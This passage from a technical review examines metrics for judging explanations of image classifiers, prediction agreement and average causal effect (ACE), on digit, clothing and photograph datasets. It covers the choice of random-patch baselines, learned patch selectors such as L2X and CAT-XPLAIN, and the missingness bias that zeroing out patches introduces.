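A perfect explanation always includes a decisive patch, so its kept images score 0.95 at every $k$ above zero.

| k | Random patches include a decisive one | Mean probability, random-patch images | ACE of a perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.688 | 0.262 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.805 | 0.145 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.944 | 0.006 |
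| 49 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 0 |

The explanation is perfect throughout, but its ACE falls from 0.395 to 0.006 because random selection gets better. Khanal and colleagues saw a similar fall on clothing images, from 0.389 with 10% of the patches kept to 0.033 with 50%, while agreement stayed near 0.99.

If the classifier instead needs all six decisive patches together, a perfect explanation still has an ACE of about 0.45 at $k = 24$, because 24 random patches contain all six less than 1% of the time. At $k = 4$ its ACE is zero, since no four patches are enough. How ACE changes with $k$ therefore also depends on how redundant the evidence in the images is.

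*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) judges evaluation metrics by how far they separate real explanation methods from random ones. By that standard, $k = 24$ is a poor choice for the images in the table, because even a perfect explanation scores almost the same as randomly chosen patches.

ACE can also be negative, as low as minus the mean probability on the random-patch images. Panda and colleagues report −0.196 for one saliency method on clothing images. A negative value means that the selected patches, on their own, support the classifier's answer less than random ones do. The selected patches may still have mattered in the full image, in combination with patches that the test removed.

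An explanation that picks patches at random has an expected ACE of zero at every $k$. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) considers a random explanation completely unfaithful and argues that a good metric should give it a recognisable score. Prediction agreement has no fixed score for random patches, which might reach 0.5 on one classifier and 0.9 on another. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) compared methods with a random mask on the deletion metric and found the metric uninformative in most cases, because most methods did no better than the mask.

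The random term doesn't help to rank explanation methods, however. If methods A and B explain the same classifier on the same images with the same $k$, it cancels:

$$\text{ACE}_A - \text{ACE}_B = \overline{P(y \mid x_{s_A})} - \overline{P(y \mid x_{s_B})}$$

The bars denote means over the images. The ranking by ACE is therefore the same as the ranking by mean probability on the kept images, and the random patches only set the zero point.

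The random-patch average doesn't cancel when we compare the ACEs of different classifiers. Suppose one classifier averages 0.90 on its kept images and 0.55 on its random-patch images, while another averages 0.95 and 0.80. The first has an ACE of 0.35 and the second only 0.15, even though the second scores higher on its kept images. Khanal and colleagues compare a selector for an existing vision transformer with CAT-XPLAIN, a different classifier, so part of the ACE gap may come from how the two classifiers respond to random patches.

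### The shape of the random patches

Random patches are usually scattered, while selected patches often sit next to each other on the same object. In a 7×7 grid, 84 of the 1,176 possible pairs of patches share a side. Four random patches form six pairs, so they contain 0.43 adjacent pairs on average, compared with four in a 2×2 block.

Randomly chosen patches are scattered, so they sample more of the image, which can make the random baseline stronger. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that a network trained to fill in missing patches can produce a plausible picture when a random 75% are hidden, which suggests that the remaining patches preserve much of the information. But a classifier trained only on whole images may perform worse on isolated patches, which would weaken the baseline.

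*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) reports signs of this second effect in a test that removes pixels. On ImageNet photographs, masking random pixels at first lowered the class score faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a common saliency method. Taken at face value, this result would make the random ranking the better explanation. The methods that did best in the test also picked isolated pixels.

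Wang and Wang then took between 15,000 and 30,000 of Grad-CAM's top pixels and masked a random subset of them. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or purely random masking, so both the information in the pixels and their isolation seem to matter. They acknowledge that they couldn't vary the two completely independently. Their result also doesn't directly apply to ACE, where both images are mostly blank and whole patches remain.

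The example with six decisive patches shows that the shape of the baseline can raise or lower ACE. Suppose the six form a 2×3 block away from the edge of the grid, and the baseline is either four scattered patches or a randomly placed 2×2 block.

| What the classifier needs to see | Four scattered patches suffice | A random 2×2 block suffices | ACE of a perfect explanation, scattered baseline | ACE of a perfect explanation, block baseline |
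|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive patch | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Two decisive patches | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Randomly scattered patches are more likely than a block of adjacent patches to include at least one decisive patch, but a block that includes one is more likely to include several. Which baseline is harder to beat depends on the classifier.

*Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks* (2025) offers a simple way to draw connected random patches. It divides 32×32 images into 64 patches, picks a random centre, and adds a random number between 0 and 2 to each patch's distance from that centre. For ACE, one could keep the $k$ patches with the smallest totals.

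*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) makes masks by enlarging a small grid of random zeros and ones with smooth interpolation and a random shift, averaging the result over each patch, and applying a threshold. Keeping the $k$ highest averages instead would fix the number of patches. The paper uses these masks to construct explanations, as does *BOREx* (2022), which favours clusters of pixels because the neighbours of an important pixel are often important too.

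These methods produce connected patches but don't copy the shape of a particular explanation. Shifting the whole mask, so that every selected patch moves the same distance in the same direction, would copy it. A 2×2 block has 36 possible positions on the 7×7 grid, so the experimenter can average over all 35 alternatives and avoid sampling noise. A selection that touches all four edges can't move unless patches that leave on one side re-enter on the other, which breaks up the shape.

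Shifting also moves patches away from the middle, where most objects are. On MNIST, many shifted patches would land on black background and make the baseline too easy to beat. One remedy is to use the mask that the same method selected for another image, which preserves a typical shape and position. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, includes a centre control as well as a random one. The equivalent for ACE would be to keep the central $k$ patches. If an explanation scores no higher than this control, it may reflect only where objects usually appear.

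The outline of the kept region can also help a classifier recognise the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared object-shaped masks with broken-up masks of the same area and found that the outline alone can help with classes such as sunglasses and obelisks. Using a shifted copy of the explanation's mask as the baseline keeps the outline the same, so the outline doesn't raise the explanation's score relative to the baseline.

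Published work that uses a shifted mask as the baseline for ACE is hard to find, and Wang and Wang's restricted random masking is about the closest substitute. The choice of baseline can change how methods rank. A single set of connected random patches would raise or lower every method's ACE by the same amount, but a shifted mask gives each method its own baseline. The random term then no longer cancels when methods are compared, and a method that had benefited mainly from the shape of its selections could drop in the ranking.

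## What the first experiments with the two metrics found

### L2X on 3s and 8s

The first published test of prediction agreement on images produced only one agreement score. Chen and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on 11,982 MNIST images of 3s and 8s, and it classified 99.7% of the test digits correctly. With four patches kept, L2X reached an agreement of 0.958, so the classifier changed its answer on about 83 of the 1,984 test images.

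L2X learns to maximise mutual information, which is how much the selected patches reveal about the classifier's answer. Up to a constant, this equals the average logarithm of the answer's probability given the selected patches alone. The second network in L2X, $Q$, estimates that probability, and the selector and $Q$ learn together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log Q(y \mid x_s)\right]$$

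Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's output on the full image, so the training needs no labels. The average cannot exceed the value that the true probabilities would give, and it gets closer to that value as $Q$ improves.

The evaluation uses the original classifier, not $Q$, to label the kept images, although that classifier wasn't trained on digits reduced to four patches. The 0.958 therefore doesn't just measure the training objective again.

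However, Chen and colleagues report no results for other explanation methods or random patches to compare with the digit result. On film reviews, agreement was 0.908 with ten words kept and 0.849 with one sentence kept. They also ran a check with people for the reviews, but not for the digits. People judged the sentiment from the ten words, and their judgements matched the classifier's answer on 84.4% of the reviews.

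In the digit images, the test also can't distinguish empty patches from removed ones, because both are black. An 8 has strokes on the left that close its loops, and a 3 has empty space there, so a natural explanation for "3" would select the empty space. But keeping four empty patches gives the same blank image as keeping nothing. A single score for both digits can't show whether the 3s passed because the selected patches contained evidence or because the classifier predicts "3" when an image has very little ink.

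### A selector that learns from damage

Panda and colleagues objected that mutual information doesn't always capture causal strength. They replaced the L2X objective with one based on removing patches, which they derived in five steps.

1. Draw the classifier as a causal graph, with an arrow from every patch to the output and no arrows between patches.
2. Cut the arrows from a set of patches $s$ and feed the output random values for those patches instead, drawn independently from their usual distributions. The causal strength of $s$ is the size of the resulting change, measured as a relative entropy.
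3. If the patches don't depend on one another, this strength equals the conditional mutual information $I(X_s; Y \mid X_{\bar{s}}) = H(Y \mid X_{\bar{s}}) - H(Y \mid X)$. The symbol $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the difference is the uncertainty that removing the selected patches adds.
4. Drop $H(Y \mid X)$, which is the same for every selection. The best selection is then the one that leaves the most uncertainty behind.
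5. Estimate this uncertainty by running the classifier on the complement image, with zeros in the selected patches, and train the selector to minimise

$$L_{sel} = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x_{\bar{s}})$$

Suppose the classifier gives a full image a 0.97 probability of being an "8". If the probability is 0.95 after the selected patches are removed, the loss is −0.14. If it falls to 0.40, the loss is −0.90, and at 0.05 it is −2.91. The selector is trained to minimize this loss, so it learns to pick the patches whose removal lowers the probability most.

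The last step departs from the derivation. With two classes, entropy peaks at ln 2, or about 0.69, when the probabilities are evenly split, but the loss has no such limit. A selector therefore gains far more by making the classifier confidently wrong (−2.91) than by leaving it undecided (−0.69).

This happens because the objective of Panda and colleagues uses the classifier's output on a damaged image in place of the true probability of the answer given the remaining patches. This substitution overestimates the quantity that the selector is meant to maximise, and nothing in the training reduces the error. The selector can therefore do well by finding patches whose removal disrupts the classifier's output, even if those patches carry little information about the class. L2X makes a similar substitution, but it gives an underestimate, and training $Q$ reduces the error.

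The third step relies on the assumption that patches are independent. If two patches on the same stroke always look alike, the second adds no information once the first is known, so its conditional mutual information is zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Training still runs when patches depend on one another, but it no longer follows that training maximises causal strength.

Redundant patches also create a mismatch between training, which measures the damage from removing patches, and evaluation, which keeps only the selected patches. Suppose two patches of a digit, A and B, are interchangeable and $k$ is 1. The original answer has a probability of 0.95 when only A is kept and 0.70 when only a third patch, C, is kept. Removing A leaves the probability at 0.93, because B is still there, while removing C leaves it at 0.80. A selector trained to find the most damaging removal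 therefore picks C, even though A would score higher in the evaluation.

### Digits, clothes and photographs

Panda and colleagues tested their selector on three pairs of classes: 3s and 8s from MNIST, T-shirts and shoes from Fashion-MNIST (28×28 grey images of clothing), and birds and trucks from CIFAR (32×32 colour photographs). They trained a small convolutional network for each pair, with accuracies of 99.74%, 99.9% and 94% respectively.

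The comparison included L2X, gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. The values for the two selectors are means over five runs. Grad-CAM and gradient saliency have one value each because they need no training. In each cell, the first number is agreement and the second is ACE.

| Images | Kept | Panda and colleagues | L2X | Grad-CAM | Gradient saliency |
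|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 patches | 0.953 / 0.351 | 0.942 / 0.318 | 0.804 / 0.127 | 0.868 / 0.242 |
| MNIST | 6 patches | 0.976 / 0.358 | 0.970 / 0.341 | 0.832 / 0.142 | 0.923 / 0.277 |
| MNIST | 8 patches | 0.985 / 0.353 | 0.981 / 0.343 | 0.844 / 0.151 | 0.958 / 0.308 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 patches | 0.910 / 0.177 | 0.885 / 0.138 | 0.589 / −0.113 | 0.558 / −0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 patches | 0.956 / 0.193 | 0.963 / 0.173 | 0.636 / −0.159 | 0.831 / 0.053 |
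| Fashion-MNIST | 8 patches | 0.978 / 0.163 | 0.970 / 0.142 | 0.679 / −0.196 | 0.927 / 0.071 |
| CIFAR | 20% of pixels | 0.600 / 0.078 | 0.510 / −0.017 | 0.580 / 0.055 | 0.551 / 0.028 |
| CIFAR | 30% of pixels | 0.720 / 0.130 | 0.600 / 0.080 | 0.660 / 0.080 | 0.570 / 0.033 |
| CIFAR | 40% of pixels | 0.780 / 0.153 | 0.660 / 0.101 | 0.710 / 0.088 | 0.610 / −0.005 |

Both selectors beat both saliency methods on the digits and the clothes, often by a wide margin. The selectors' scores were much closer to each other. On the digits with four patches kept, the new selector led by 0.011 in agreement, with a standard error of about 0.0045 estimated from the spread over five runs. It led by 0.033 in ACE, with a standard error of about 0.0055, so the difference between them is clearer in ACE.

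Chen and colleagues had reported 0.958 for L2X, which is higher than both selectors' scores here. That is 0.016 above the 0.942 from the rerun, a larger difference than the gap between the two methods. Each paper trained its own classifiers and selectors, and such details seem to matter as much as the choice of objective.

It is still surprising that a selector trained by removing patches does so well on a test that keeps them. One possible reason is that these images contain few interchangeable patches, so the same ones are both sufficient and necessary. Another is that Panda and colleagues train their selector against the same classifier that is later used to evaluate it, while L2X learns from the responses of $Q$. The resulting advantage might not hold with a different evaluator.

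The evidence from the photographs is weaker. Grad-CAM has higher agreement than L2X at all three sizes. When 20% of the pixels are kept, the new selector beats Grad-CAM by only 0.020, while the selector's standard deviation over five runs is 0.060 and L2X's is 0.130. When 40% are kept, the selector's lead over Grad-CAM grows to 0.070, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

### Where agreement and ACE disagree

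On Fashion-MNIST with six patches kept, L2X has higher agreement than the new selector (0.963 against 0.956) but lower ACE (0.173 against 0.193). ACE's random term cancels when methods are compared on the same classifier, so the mean probability for L2X's kept images is about 0.020 lower, even though they cross the 0.5 threshold slightly more often. Chance could have produced this reversal, because the difference in agreement is about one standard error and the difference in ACE is just under two.

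With four patches kept, Grad-CAM's agreement on the same images is 0.589, slightly better than a coin toss, but its ACE is −0.113, so random patches would have supported the classifier's answer more. With eight patches, agreement rises to 0.679 and ACE falls to −0.196, so the extra patches must have helped random selection more than they helped Grad-CAM.

Panda and colleagues report only the difference between the two probabilities in ACE, so a negative value has more than one possible explanation. Random patches could do very well, which is plausible because a T-shirt and a shoe differ in most parts of the image. Grad-CAM's patches could also push the classifier toward the other class.

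The published numbers narrow this down a little. In a two-class task, every matching image gives the original class at least 0.5 and every other image gives it at most 0.5. With agreement $a$, the mean probability on the kept images must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{a}{2} \;\le\; \overline{P(y \mid x_s)} \;\le\; \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Subtracting ACE from this gives a range for the mean on random-patch images. For Grad-CAM with eight patches, the random mean must be at least 0.340 + 0.196, or about 0.54. All four methods have the same random mean, apart from noise in the draws, so the other rows constrain it too. The selector of Panda and colleagues has an agreement of 0.978 and an ACE of 0.163, so the random mean can be at most 0.989 − 0.163, or about 0.83.

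The classifier therefore gave its original answer a mean probability between 0.54 and 0.83 when shown eight random patches, and between 0.34 and 0.63 when shown Grad-CAM's patches. If the true means are near the top of these ranges, Grad-CAM's patches were mildly helpful, though less so than random ones; if they are near the bottom, Grad-CAM's patches were misleading. Reporting both means alongside their difference would have shown which was the case, without running the classifier again.

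### CAT-XPLAIN and its selection token

A vision transformer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and passes information between the tokens through layers of attention. It normally also has a class token, whose final state gives the class probabilities. Khanal and colleagues add a selection token, and an output layer turns its final state into a probability for each patch. The system draws the explanation's $k$ patches from these probabilities.

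They chose a transformer because the method of Panda and colleagues ignores relations between patches, which attention can use. Yet they keep the selection loss that came out of that method and add it to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = \lambda\,\text{CE} + (1 - \lambda)\,L_{sel}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the true class a high probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. Khanal and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset and each share of patches, getting values from 0.5 to 0.9.

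When a selector is trained separately, the classifier is fixed, so the selector can lower $L_{sel}$ only by choosing different patches. In CAT-XPLAIN, both losses train the same network, so the classifier can also learn to change its prediction when the selected patches are removed. Its explanations may then be faithful, because the network depends on those patches, but the training has created some of that dependence.

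For comparison, Khanal and colleagues trained an ordinary vision transformer on each pair of classes and a separate transformer as its selector, using the loss from Panda and colleagues. The ordinary classifiers had accuracies of 0.993 on MNIST, 0.999 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.895 on CIFAR. The table's last column gives CAT-XPLAIN's accuracy on full images.

| Images | Patches kept | Agreement, separate selector | Agreement, CAT-XPLAIN | ACE, separate selector | ACE, CAT-XPLAIN | Accuracy, CAT-XPLAIN |
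|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 0.744 | 0.936 | 0.215 | 0.422 | 0.968 |
| MNIST | 10% | 0.891 | 0.953 | 0.332 | 0.430 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | 25% | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.302 | 0.415 | 0.982 |
| MNIST | 50% | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.196 | 0.318 | 0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.997 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.997 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.195 | 0.449 | 0.994 |
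| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 0.316 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR | 5% | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR | 10% | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.122 | 0.280 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR | 25% | 0.774 | 0.820 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR | 50% | 0.778 | 0.832 | 0.130 | 0.269 | 0.847 |

CAT-XPLAIN has the higher ACE in all twelve rows and the higher agreement in eight. Its best result is on the digits with 5% of the patches kept (two or three patches), where agreement rises from 0.744 to 0.936. Several of the other differences in agreement are tiny. Khanal and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so it's hard to say how many of the smaller gaps would appear again in a second run.

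The tuning also favours CAT-XPLAIN, which had its own $\lambda$ for every row, while the separate selector reused the depth and width that suited the classifier. A better-tuned selector might have narrowed the gap.

The new network is also less accurate. Its accuracy on CIFAR is between 82.5% and 84.7%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary transformer, so it makes roughly one and a half times as many mistakes. On the digits, the error rate at least doubles, from 0.7% to between 1.4% and 3.2%. Khanal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Prediction agreement doesn't measure it, because a less accurate classifier can still make the same prediction from the top-k patches as from the full image.

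### The same agreement with very different ACE

With half the Fashion-MNIST patches kept, agreement is almost the same for the separate selector (0.986) and CAT-XPLAIN (0.987), but ACE is 0.033 for the selector and 0.316 for CAT-XPLAIN. The random-patch term no longer cancels when the two ACE scores are compared, because they involve different classifiers. Khanal and colleagues don't report the two terms of ACE separately, so quite different values of those terms would fit the published scores. The probabilities in this table are invented, but all are consistent with the reported scores.

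| Possible reading | Classifier | Mean probability, kept images | Mean probability, random-patch images | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches differ | Ordinary transformer | 0.980 | 0.947 | 0.033 |
| Random patches differ | CAT-XPLAIN | 0.980 | 0.664 | 0.316 |
| Kept patches differ | Ordinary transformer | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.033 |
| Kept patches differ | CAT-XPLAIN | 0.916 | 0.600 | 0.316 |

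If the difference comes from the kept patches, CAT-XPLAIN's selections support its answers much better, and the separate selector's images only narrowly pass the agreement test. If it comes from the random patches, both selections work equally well, and CAT-XPLAIN performs worse on a random half of the image. I think the second explanation is more likely, because the first would require a classifier with 99.9% accuracy to score just above 0.5 on half an image, but no published number rules out the first.

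Even a weak result on random patches has two possible explanations. CAT-XPLAIN may have learned to rely on a few patches, some of which are often missing from a random half of the image. Or its training may have made it lose confidence whenever many patches are blacked out. Giving CAT-XPLAIN's selected patches to the ordinary transformer would help separate the quality of the patches from the behaviour of the classifier. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

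The classifier can matter more than the selection method. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss of Panda and colleagues gives an ACE of 0.177 with four patches kept and a small convolutional network as the classifier. With a transformer and 10% of the patches kept (about five), it gives 0.389. That difference of 0.212 is more than five times the largest gap between the two selectors on this dataset. Khanal and colleagues adapted their code from the earlier paper's code, so a completely different implementation probably doesn't explain the difference, but the selector network changed along with the classifier.

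### Larger images and more classes

All these results come from a few small networks choosing between two classes in images of at most 32×32 pixels. With only two classes, even a worthless explanation can score about one half on agreement. Patches are also coarser in small images, since a 4×4 patch covers 2% of a digit image but 0.03% of a 224×224 photograph.

Few papers from 2023 to 2026 report either score on larger images. The closest match for prediction agreement is the insertion test of Vandenhirtz and Vogt, who used 224×224 photographs and up to 1,000 classes. They add the most important pixels to a black image and count how often the network makes its original prediction again. They take that original prediction from the network's own masked input, whereas the earlier papers took it from the full image.

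This test of agreement exposed a problem that accuracy alone would have missed in COMET, a system that learns to dim unimportant pixels without blacking them out. On COCO-10, a set of everyday photographs in ten classes, COMET had an accuracy of 88.43%. But with only the top 40% of pixels kept and the rest black, its prediction matched the original just 60% of the time. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also inverted its masks, so that the supposedly least important regions were the clearest, and accuracy was still 87.98%. The network had been getting much of its information from the dimmed pixels.

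In the same experiments, classifiers lost little accuracy when trained on images with evenly spaced pixels masked. A classifier trained with 60% of each COCO-10 photograph hidden in this way reached 86.79% accuracy, against 89.36% for one given the whole photographs. On ImageNet, with half the pixels hidden, the accuracies were 70.66% and 71.22%. If ACE used scattered pixels as its baseline for such classifiers, even an excellent explanation could get only a very low score.

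Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, require each explanation to pass the agreement test on its own image. They call a set of features a "baseline sufficient reason" if the top class stays the same when all other features take fixed baseline values. They prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

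Like CAT-XPLAIN, the method of Bassan and colleagues trains one network both to classify and to select features. But its extra losses reward the network for selecting few features and for keeping its answer when only those features remain. The network is therefore trained to do what the keep-only test measures, whereas CAT-XPLAIN's selection loss rewards damage to the prediction. Bassan and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet and to smaller images.

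The algorithm in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) ranks the pixels and adds them until the classifier's output agrees with its output on the whole image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) likewise defines a causal explanation as a minimal set of pixels that the classifier assigns to the original top class. Agreement is 1 by construction for all these explanations, so they have to be compared by size instead.

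*PatchGen* (2026) uses photographs from VLCS, a collection that combines several image datasets. It measures how much accuracy drops when the unselected patches are perturbed, and how much it drops when the selected patches are perturbed instead. The drop was small in the first case and large in the second. Every patch with a mask value of at least 0.5 counts as selected, so the number of selected patches varies between images and the result doesn't correspond to agreement at any single $k$.

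Published values of ACE in the form that Panda and colleagues introduced are even rarer for larger images. The score remains largely untested with hundreds of classes, where random patches might leave the original class with almost no probability.

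## How zeroing out patches changes what the classifier does

Both scores depend on how the classifier responds to an image that is mostly zeros. Keeping four patches of a digit turns the other 45 black, which is 92% of the image. The classifier learned only from whole digits, so such images are out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and training did not determine how it should respond to them. If the prediction changes, the missing patches may have held evidence that the classifier needed, or the black area itself may have pushed the output towards another class.

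Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, describe a way to hide part of an image without putting anything arbitrary in its place. They average the classifier's output over everything that the hidden part could plausibly have contained:

$$P^*(y \mid x_s) = \int P(y \mid x_s, u)\, p(u \mid x_s)\, du$$

Here $u$ is one possible content of the missing patches, and $p(u \mid x_s)$ is how likely that content is, given the kept patches. The fall in probability after zeroing then splits into two parts:

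$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_s) = \left[P(y \mid x) - P^*(y \mid x_s)\right] + \left[P^*(y \mid x_s) - P(y \mid x_s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of lost evidence, and the second is the effect of the zeros. Suppose the full image scores 0.97, the average over plausible contents for the removed patches is 0.88, and the image with those patches zeroed scores 0.55. Of the total fall of 0.42, only 0.09 comes from lost evidence, and the other 0.33 comes from the zeros. The explanation looks poor because of the large total fall, even though the kept patches contain nearly everything that mattered.

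ACE cancels any shift in the classifier's output that the kept image shares with the random-patch image, but it can't correct for the classifier becoming less sensitive to which patches remain. If so many patches are blacked out that the classifier gives the same output for every image, the kept patches and the random ones score the same, and ACE is zero for every explanation.

### From photographs to crossword puzzles

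In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this distortion missingness bias. They tested two networks of similar size, both trained with the same basic data augmentation, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and can't skip patches, so they blacked out patches of 16×16 pixels. For ViT-S, a vision transformer, they dropped the tokens of the missing patches instead. They removed patches in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first.

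Removing half the patches at random concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly across the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to attribute to lost evidence.

Jain and colleagues then used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how similar the new predictions were to the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, while those of ViT-S stayed close. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

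"Crossword puzzle" is an understandable answer because blacking out patches adds straight edges that were not in the photograph. A 224×224-pixel photograph divided into 16×16-pixel patches forms a 14×14 grid with 364 pairs of neighbours. If a random half of the patches turns black, about 183 pairs have one black patch and one visible patch, and each of those pairs adds an edge 16 pixels long. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives 0 on an even stretch of sky with brightness 0.6, but −0.6 where the sky meets a black patch on its right.

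The bias can make a faithful explanation indistinguishable from a random one. Jain and colleagues tested explanations of ResNet-50 and ViT-S from LIME, a method that hides parts of an image many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. For each network, they removed the top patches according to four rankings: the network's own explanation, the explanation of an identical network trained from a different random start, the explanation of the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed them most often, and the random ranking had little effect.

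Part of the failure may lie in the ResNet-50 explanations, since LIME also hides patches to produce them. Jain and colleagues generated explanations for ResNet-50 using eight different fill colours, and these agreed with one another hardly more than random explanations did. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing made the rankings distinguishable, but it meant testing a different model.

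Transformers are not immune. In Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a vision transformer correctly answered "tumor" for a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when irrelevant patches turned black and the tumour was still in view. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when the masking spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. They measure the bias by comparing class frequencies:

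$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of full images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of randomly masked images. If a digit classifier divides the full images evenly between 3 and 8 but labels 90% of the masked ones as 3, the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or 0.37. A bias of zero does not show that masking leaves individual predictions unchanged. A classifier that labeled every masked 3 as an 8 and every masked 8 as a 3 would keep the frequencies equal, so its bias and its prediction agreement would both be zero.

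Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a remedy that takes little compute and corrects the network's output without changing the network. It multiplies the raw class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, which takes only six numbers for two classes. They fit these numbers so that the corrected answer on a randomly masked image matches the original answer on the full image. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining or attention masking did. But its training target is almost the same as prediction agreement on random-patch images, so using it before the test would probably raise the random baseline. The test would also evaluate the corrected classifier instead of the original.

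### When the evidence is dark

Zeroing out patches also causes the problem seen with L2X. If an explanation of "3" selects the dark gaps on its left, keeping only those patches leaves a blank image, so the test can't show that the gaps matter. Dark patches are common because, as Senetaire and colleagues note, only 19% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are lit.

Suppose 25 of the 49 patches in an image of a 3 are completely dark. There are 12,650 ways to choose four of them, and keeping any four while zeroing out the rest gives the same blank image. An explanation that selects the gaps in the 3 gets the same score as one that selects the corners, and whether that score is good depends only on the classifier's output for the blank image. If random-patch images average 0.60 for "3", the average causal effect is positive only when the classifier gives the blank image more than 0.60.

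| Probability of "3" on a blank image | Match | Individual effect, gaps selected | Individual effect, corners selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | no | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Zeroing out patches can make an 8 look like a 3. This happens when an explanation keeps only patches on the right, leaving the left side of the digit black. A classifier that then predicts "3" may be responding to gaps that the test created. The masked image doesn't show whether a stroke ended at the edge of a patch or continued into a removed one. Zeroing may therefore favour 3s over 8s, which is another reason to report agreement by class.

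The problem affects only patches that are entirely black. A patch that shows the tip of a stroke and the darkness beyond it still carries evidence of the gap. Removing patches instead of keeping them doesn't help, because blacking out a black patch doesn't change the image.

Averaging the classifier's output over plausible contents for the removed patches would solve the problem. Suppose four patches are all dark in 95% of 3s and in 5% of 8s, and the two digits are equally common. Among digits with those four patches dark, 95% are 3s, so an accurate classifier would give "3" an average probability of about 0.95. The same four patches would then count as strong evidence, which suggests that the problem comes from the replacement value and not from keeping only some of the patches.

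### What zero means after normalisation

Zero isn't always black. Most image classifiers expect normalised input, where $\mu$ is the mean of the training pixels and $\sigma$ their standard deviation:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Zeroing patches before normalisation makes them black, while zeroing them afterwards gives each missing pixel the mean colour, $\mu$. With the constants most ImageNet classifiers use, this mean is 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, a dull greyish brown. Black has the normalised values −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80.

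Whether patches are set to zero before or after normalization matters for the dark gaps of a 3. With the usual MNIST mean of 0.1307 and standard deviation of 0.3081, normalization turns black into −0.42, so a zero filled in afterward is dark grey. Four dark patches would then stand out faintly against the grey, and the classifier could in principle use them. However, it was not trained on digits with a grey background, so the image is still out of distribution. Two papers that both report filling with zeros may have run different tests, and readers can tell only if the papers say whether the zeros were filled in before or after normalization.

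### Replacement values compared

Every replacement value depends on an assumption about what the classifier will treat as neutral.

| Replacement | What the classifier receives for a missing patch | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Black, or the mean colour if zeroing follows normalisation | Zero carries no evidence |
| Mean | One average colour | An average colour favours no class |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the patch | Smoothing destroys the evidence |
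| Inpainting | A generated guess | The guesses are as varied and as likely as real content |
| Noisy linear imputation | Averages of neighbouring pixels, plus noise | Neighbours predict a missing pixel well |
| Attention masking | Nothing | The network can work with an incomplete set of tokens |

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. The bias also appeared at every patch size from 14×14 to 56×56, but it was weaker for very large patches, perhaps because they add fewer artificial edges for the same masked area.

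Blurring a patch instead of zeroing it gives softer borders and roughly the right colours, which reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. However, Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the class of photographs that were blurred all over. In a test that keeps only the top patches, a recognisable background would let almost any explanation pass. Images that keep random patches would be just as recognisable, so ACE would shrink even for a good explanation.

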